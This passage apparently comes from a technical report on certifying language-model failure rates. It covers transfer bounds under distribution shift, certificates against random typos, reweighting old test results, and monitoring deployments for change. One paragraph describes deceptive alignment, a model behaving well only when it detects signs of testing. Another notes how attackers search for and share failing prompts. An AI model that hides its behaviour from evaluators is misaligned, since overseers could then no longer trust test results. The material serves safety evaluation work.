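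The forecast assumes that the trend among the riskiest test prompts continues. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful response. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the fitted curve would be the same as if the phrase had no effect. There is an 83% chance that at least one of 90,000 later prompts contains it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test size, while forecasting for a deployment with billions of prompts requires extrapolating further.

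### Two rules for a changed distribution

The 3/n bound and the forecasts all assume that users' prompts come from the tested distribution $D$. Suppose they come from a different distribution $D'$, while the model and its set of failing prompts $F$ stay the same. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts $A$:

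$$d = \max_A |D'(A) - D(A)| .$$

Since $F$ is one of these sets, the failure rate rises by at most $d$:

$$D'(F) \le D(F) + d .$$

A second rule applies if no prompt becomes more than $k$ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of the failing prompts gives

$$D'(F) = \sum_{x \in F} D'(x) \le \sum_{x \in F} k\, D(x) = k\, D(F) .$$

If the share of Welsh prompts rises from 1% to 5%, with no change in what people ask within each language, then $d$ is 4 percentage points and $k$ is 5. Both rules give an upper limit of 5%. The earlier model that never failed in English and always failed in Welsh would reach that limit, while the one that failed on 1% of prompts in each language would stay at 1%.

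If $k = 50$, a failure rate of 1% can rise to 50%. This could happen to a medical chatbot if 1% of prompts concern one drug, the model gets all of those wrong, and a safety scare raises their share to half. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% after any change with $k = 50$ requires an original rate of at most 0.02%. Certifying this takes about 15,000 prompts with no failures.

For rare failures, the second rule can give a much better bound. In the drug example, $d$ is 49 percentage points. If the original failure rate were one in a million, the second rule would limit the new rate to 50 in a million, whereas the first would allow about 49%. But $k$ is infinite if users send even one prompt that was impossible under $D$. One can combine the rules to handle a few such prompts:

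$$D'(F) \le k\, D(F) + e ,$$

where $e$ is the share of $D'$ made up of prompts that became more than $k$ times as likely.

Lists of old and new prompts are not enough to find $d$ or $k$, because nearly every long prompt appears only once. Two lists with no prompts in common could come from the same distribution or from completely different ones. If a program generates the prompts, one can calculate an upper limit on $k$ from its settings. For example, if one option becomes five times as likely in each of two independent draws, then $k \le 25$.

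### Random changes to wording and layout

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, prove a transfer lemma of the combined form. They study random typos, invisible characters and changes of layout, and treat each as a random shift in the numbers inside the model. Let $P$ be the true distribution of these shifts and $U$ the uniform distribution over a box $B$ with volume $V$. For any set of shifts $A$, such as those that cause an error,

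$$P(A) \le C V \cdot U(A) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $C$ limits the density of $P$ inside the box and $\varepsilon$ limits the probability of a shift outside it. The product $CV$ plays the role of $k$. With $CV = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a failure rate of 3% under uniform shifts guarantees at most 10% under the real ones.

The factor $CV$ can be very large in high dimensions. For example, it can exceed $10^{169}$ if the density of $P$ can be 1.1 times the uniform density in each of 4,096 independent coordinates. For classifiers, Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the correct answer with each incorrect answer separately and track only how much the margin between them changes.

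Their certificate for a single prompt requires this lead to be large enough, given the average and spread of the shifts. At least 90% of the prompt's random variants then get the correct answer. To extend the claim to a distribution, they count the certified prompts $s$ in a sample of $m$. With 95% confidence, the accuracy on random variants of new prompts is at least

$$0.9 \left( \frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}} \right),$$

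or zero if this is negative. Each task had 30 prompts for this step, so the guarantee could not exceed 68% even if all 30 were certified. The average guarantees were much lower:

| Model | Layout changes, original | Layout changes, debiased | Text changes, original | Text changes, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.7% | 22.9% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
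| Qwen3 8B | 2.0% | 37.9% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

Debiasing uses the input to predict the average shift in the model's scores, then subtracts that shift. It usually improved accuracy on altered prompts but often lowered it on unaltered ones.

These guarantees depend on the range of shifts, which is estimated from sampled variants. The printed formula for the average shift seems wrong because it uses half the width of the range. If shifts range evenly from −2 to 0, the average is −1, but the formula gives 1, which could lead to false certificates. In tests, variants of certified prompts were almost always classified correctly, so the experiments may have used the right average. The guarantee covers only random changes, and someone who looks for a harmful typo could do much more damage.

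### Reweighting old test results

Developers often have scored test results from an old distribution and unscored prompts from a new one. Prompt Risk Control, a method from Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, can use both. The method mainly helps developers choose a system prompt, by computing an upper bound on a measure such as average or median toxicity for each candidate. The bounds normally assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. To correct for a shift, the method works as follows:

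1. Train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, and use it to estimate the ratio $w(x) = D'(x)/D(x)$ for each old prompt.
2. Keep each old prompt with probability $w(x)/b$, where $b$ is at least as large as the highest estimated ratio.
3. Compute the bound from the results for the prompts that remain.
4. Loosen the bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

In the Welsh example, the ratio is 5 for Welsh prompts and about 0.96 for English ones. From 10,000 old prompts, the method would keep all 100 in Welsh and about 1,900 of the 9,900 in English. The remaining sample is 5% Welsh, as in the new distribution, but only a fifth of the original size.

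Zollo and colleagues tested this on a chatbot, using 40,000 scored prompts from a general dataset and 38,961 unscored prompts from people trying to provoke harmful responses. They bounded the median toxicity score:

| | Median toxicity on the new prompts |
|---|---|
| Bound without correction | 0.00078 |
| Measured on held-out responses | 0.00083 |
| Bound with correction | 0.01541 |

The uncorrected bound narrowly fails, while the corrected bound holds but is about 19 times the measured value. Even with a low median, nearly half of the responses could be much more toxic, so this result is weak evidence about rare failures.

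The correction is generally poorly suited to rare failures. If the intervals for the estimated ratios are up to $\epsilon$ wide, it adds $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the bound on the failure rate. With a width of 0.05, it can't certify a failure rate below about 5.3%. It also assumes that the ratio changes smoothly between similar prompts and that the unscored prompts are a random sample of future use. Zollo and colleagues consider it unclear how to give a useful bound for an arbitrary shift without data from the new distribution.

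### People who choose their prompts

Someone who wants the model to fail can find one failing prompt $x^*$ and send it repeatedly. The new distribution then contains only that prompt, and the failure rate is 100%. Both transfer rules still hold, but they give no protection, because $d$ is $1 - D(x^*)$ and $k$ is $1/D(x^*)$. If $x^*$ has probability one in a trillion under $D$, $d$ is almost 1 and $k$ is a trillion.

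With a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who only draws random prompts from $D$ has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 300 attempts. Attackers who learn from each response may need far fewer, and if they publish a working prompt, others can use it immediately.

A claim about every prompt in a set, such as domain certification's bound on a given off-topic response, holds for whichever prompt an attacker chooses from that set. Similarly, a guarantee over all bounded edits holds for whichever edit the attacker chooses. But if that guarantee covers only 92% of harmful requests, an attacker who also chooses the request can start with one of the other 8%. Claims about a share or an average of randomly drawn prompts don't hold for deliberately chosen prompts unless the failure rate is proven to be exactly zero, which sampling cannot do.

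The model itself could also cause a mismatch. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects signs of being tested. They suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to include any prompt the model might meet in use. Each real prompt would then have a tiny probability in the test, so $k$ would be huge and the certified failure rate would have to be extremely low. Ordinary sampling can't establish such a low rate, which is one of their reasons for studying rare outputs.

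### When to compute a new certificate

Any change to the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings or oracle requires a new certificate. An outside provider that hosts the model may make some of these changes without telling the developer.

Changes in users' prompts are harder to notice. A developer can check a random sample of recent conversations for failures. If the certificate limits failures to 0.1% and five of 1,000 recent prompts fail, something is probably wrong, since a rate of 0.1% would produce five or more failures in only about 0.4% of such samples. User complaints help find problems, but they can't replace this check because they aren't a random sample.

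A shift in the prompt distribution may be detectable before any failure occurs. One can train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from recent ones and measure its accuracy $a$ on new examples, half from each group. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance $d$ is at least $2a - 1$, so an accuracy of 60% means that $d$ is at least 0.2. An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the distributions match, because a better classifier might find a difference.

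Prompts in a new language or from a new tool may have had zero probability under the test distribution, in which case $k$ is infinite. Many slight variations of one request from the same account suggest that someone is searching for a failure. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest $q(x)$ among recent prompts, which can rise before a harmful response occurs. They also suggest updating the forecast as new prompts arrive to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

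A bound on the failure rate stays valid as use grows, but it may no longer be low enough. If traffic grows tenfold, the developer needs a bound ten times lower to keep the same limit on expected failures, and therefore about ten times as many test prompts.

Each new certificate needs a fresh random sample of current prompts, and recomputing it every month creates more chances for error. To be 95% confident that all twelve certificates in a year are correct, the developer needs about 99.6% confidence each month. This raises the bound on the failure rate when the sample contains no failures from $3/n$ to about $5.5/n$. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% then takes about 550 prompts a month. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about 5.5 million, and users' prompts may have changed again before the developer can finish checking them.
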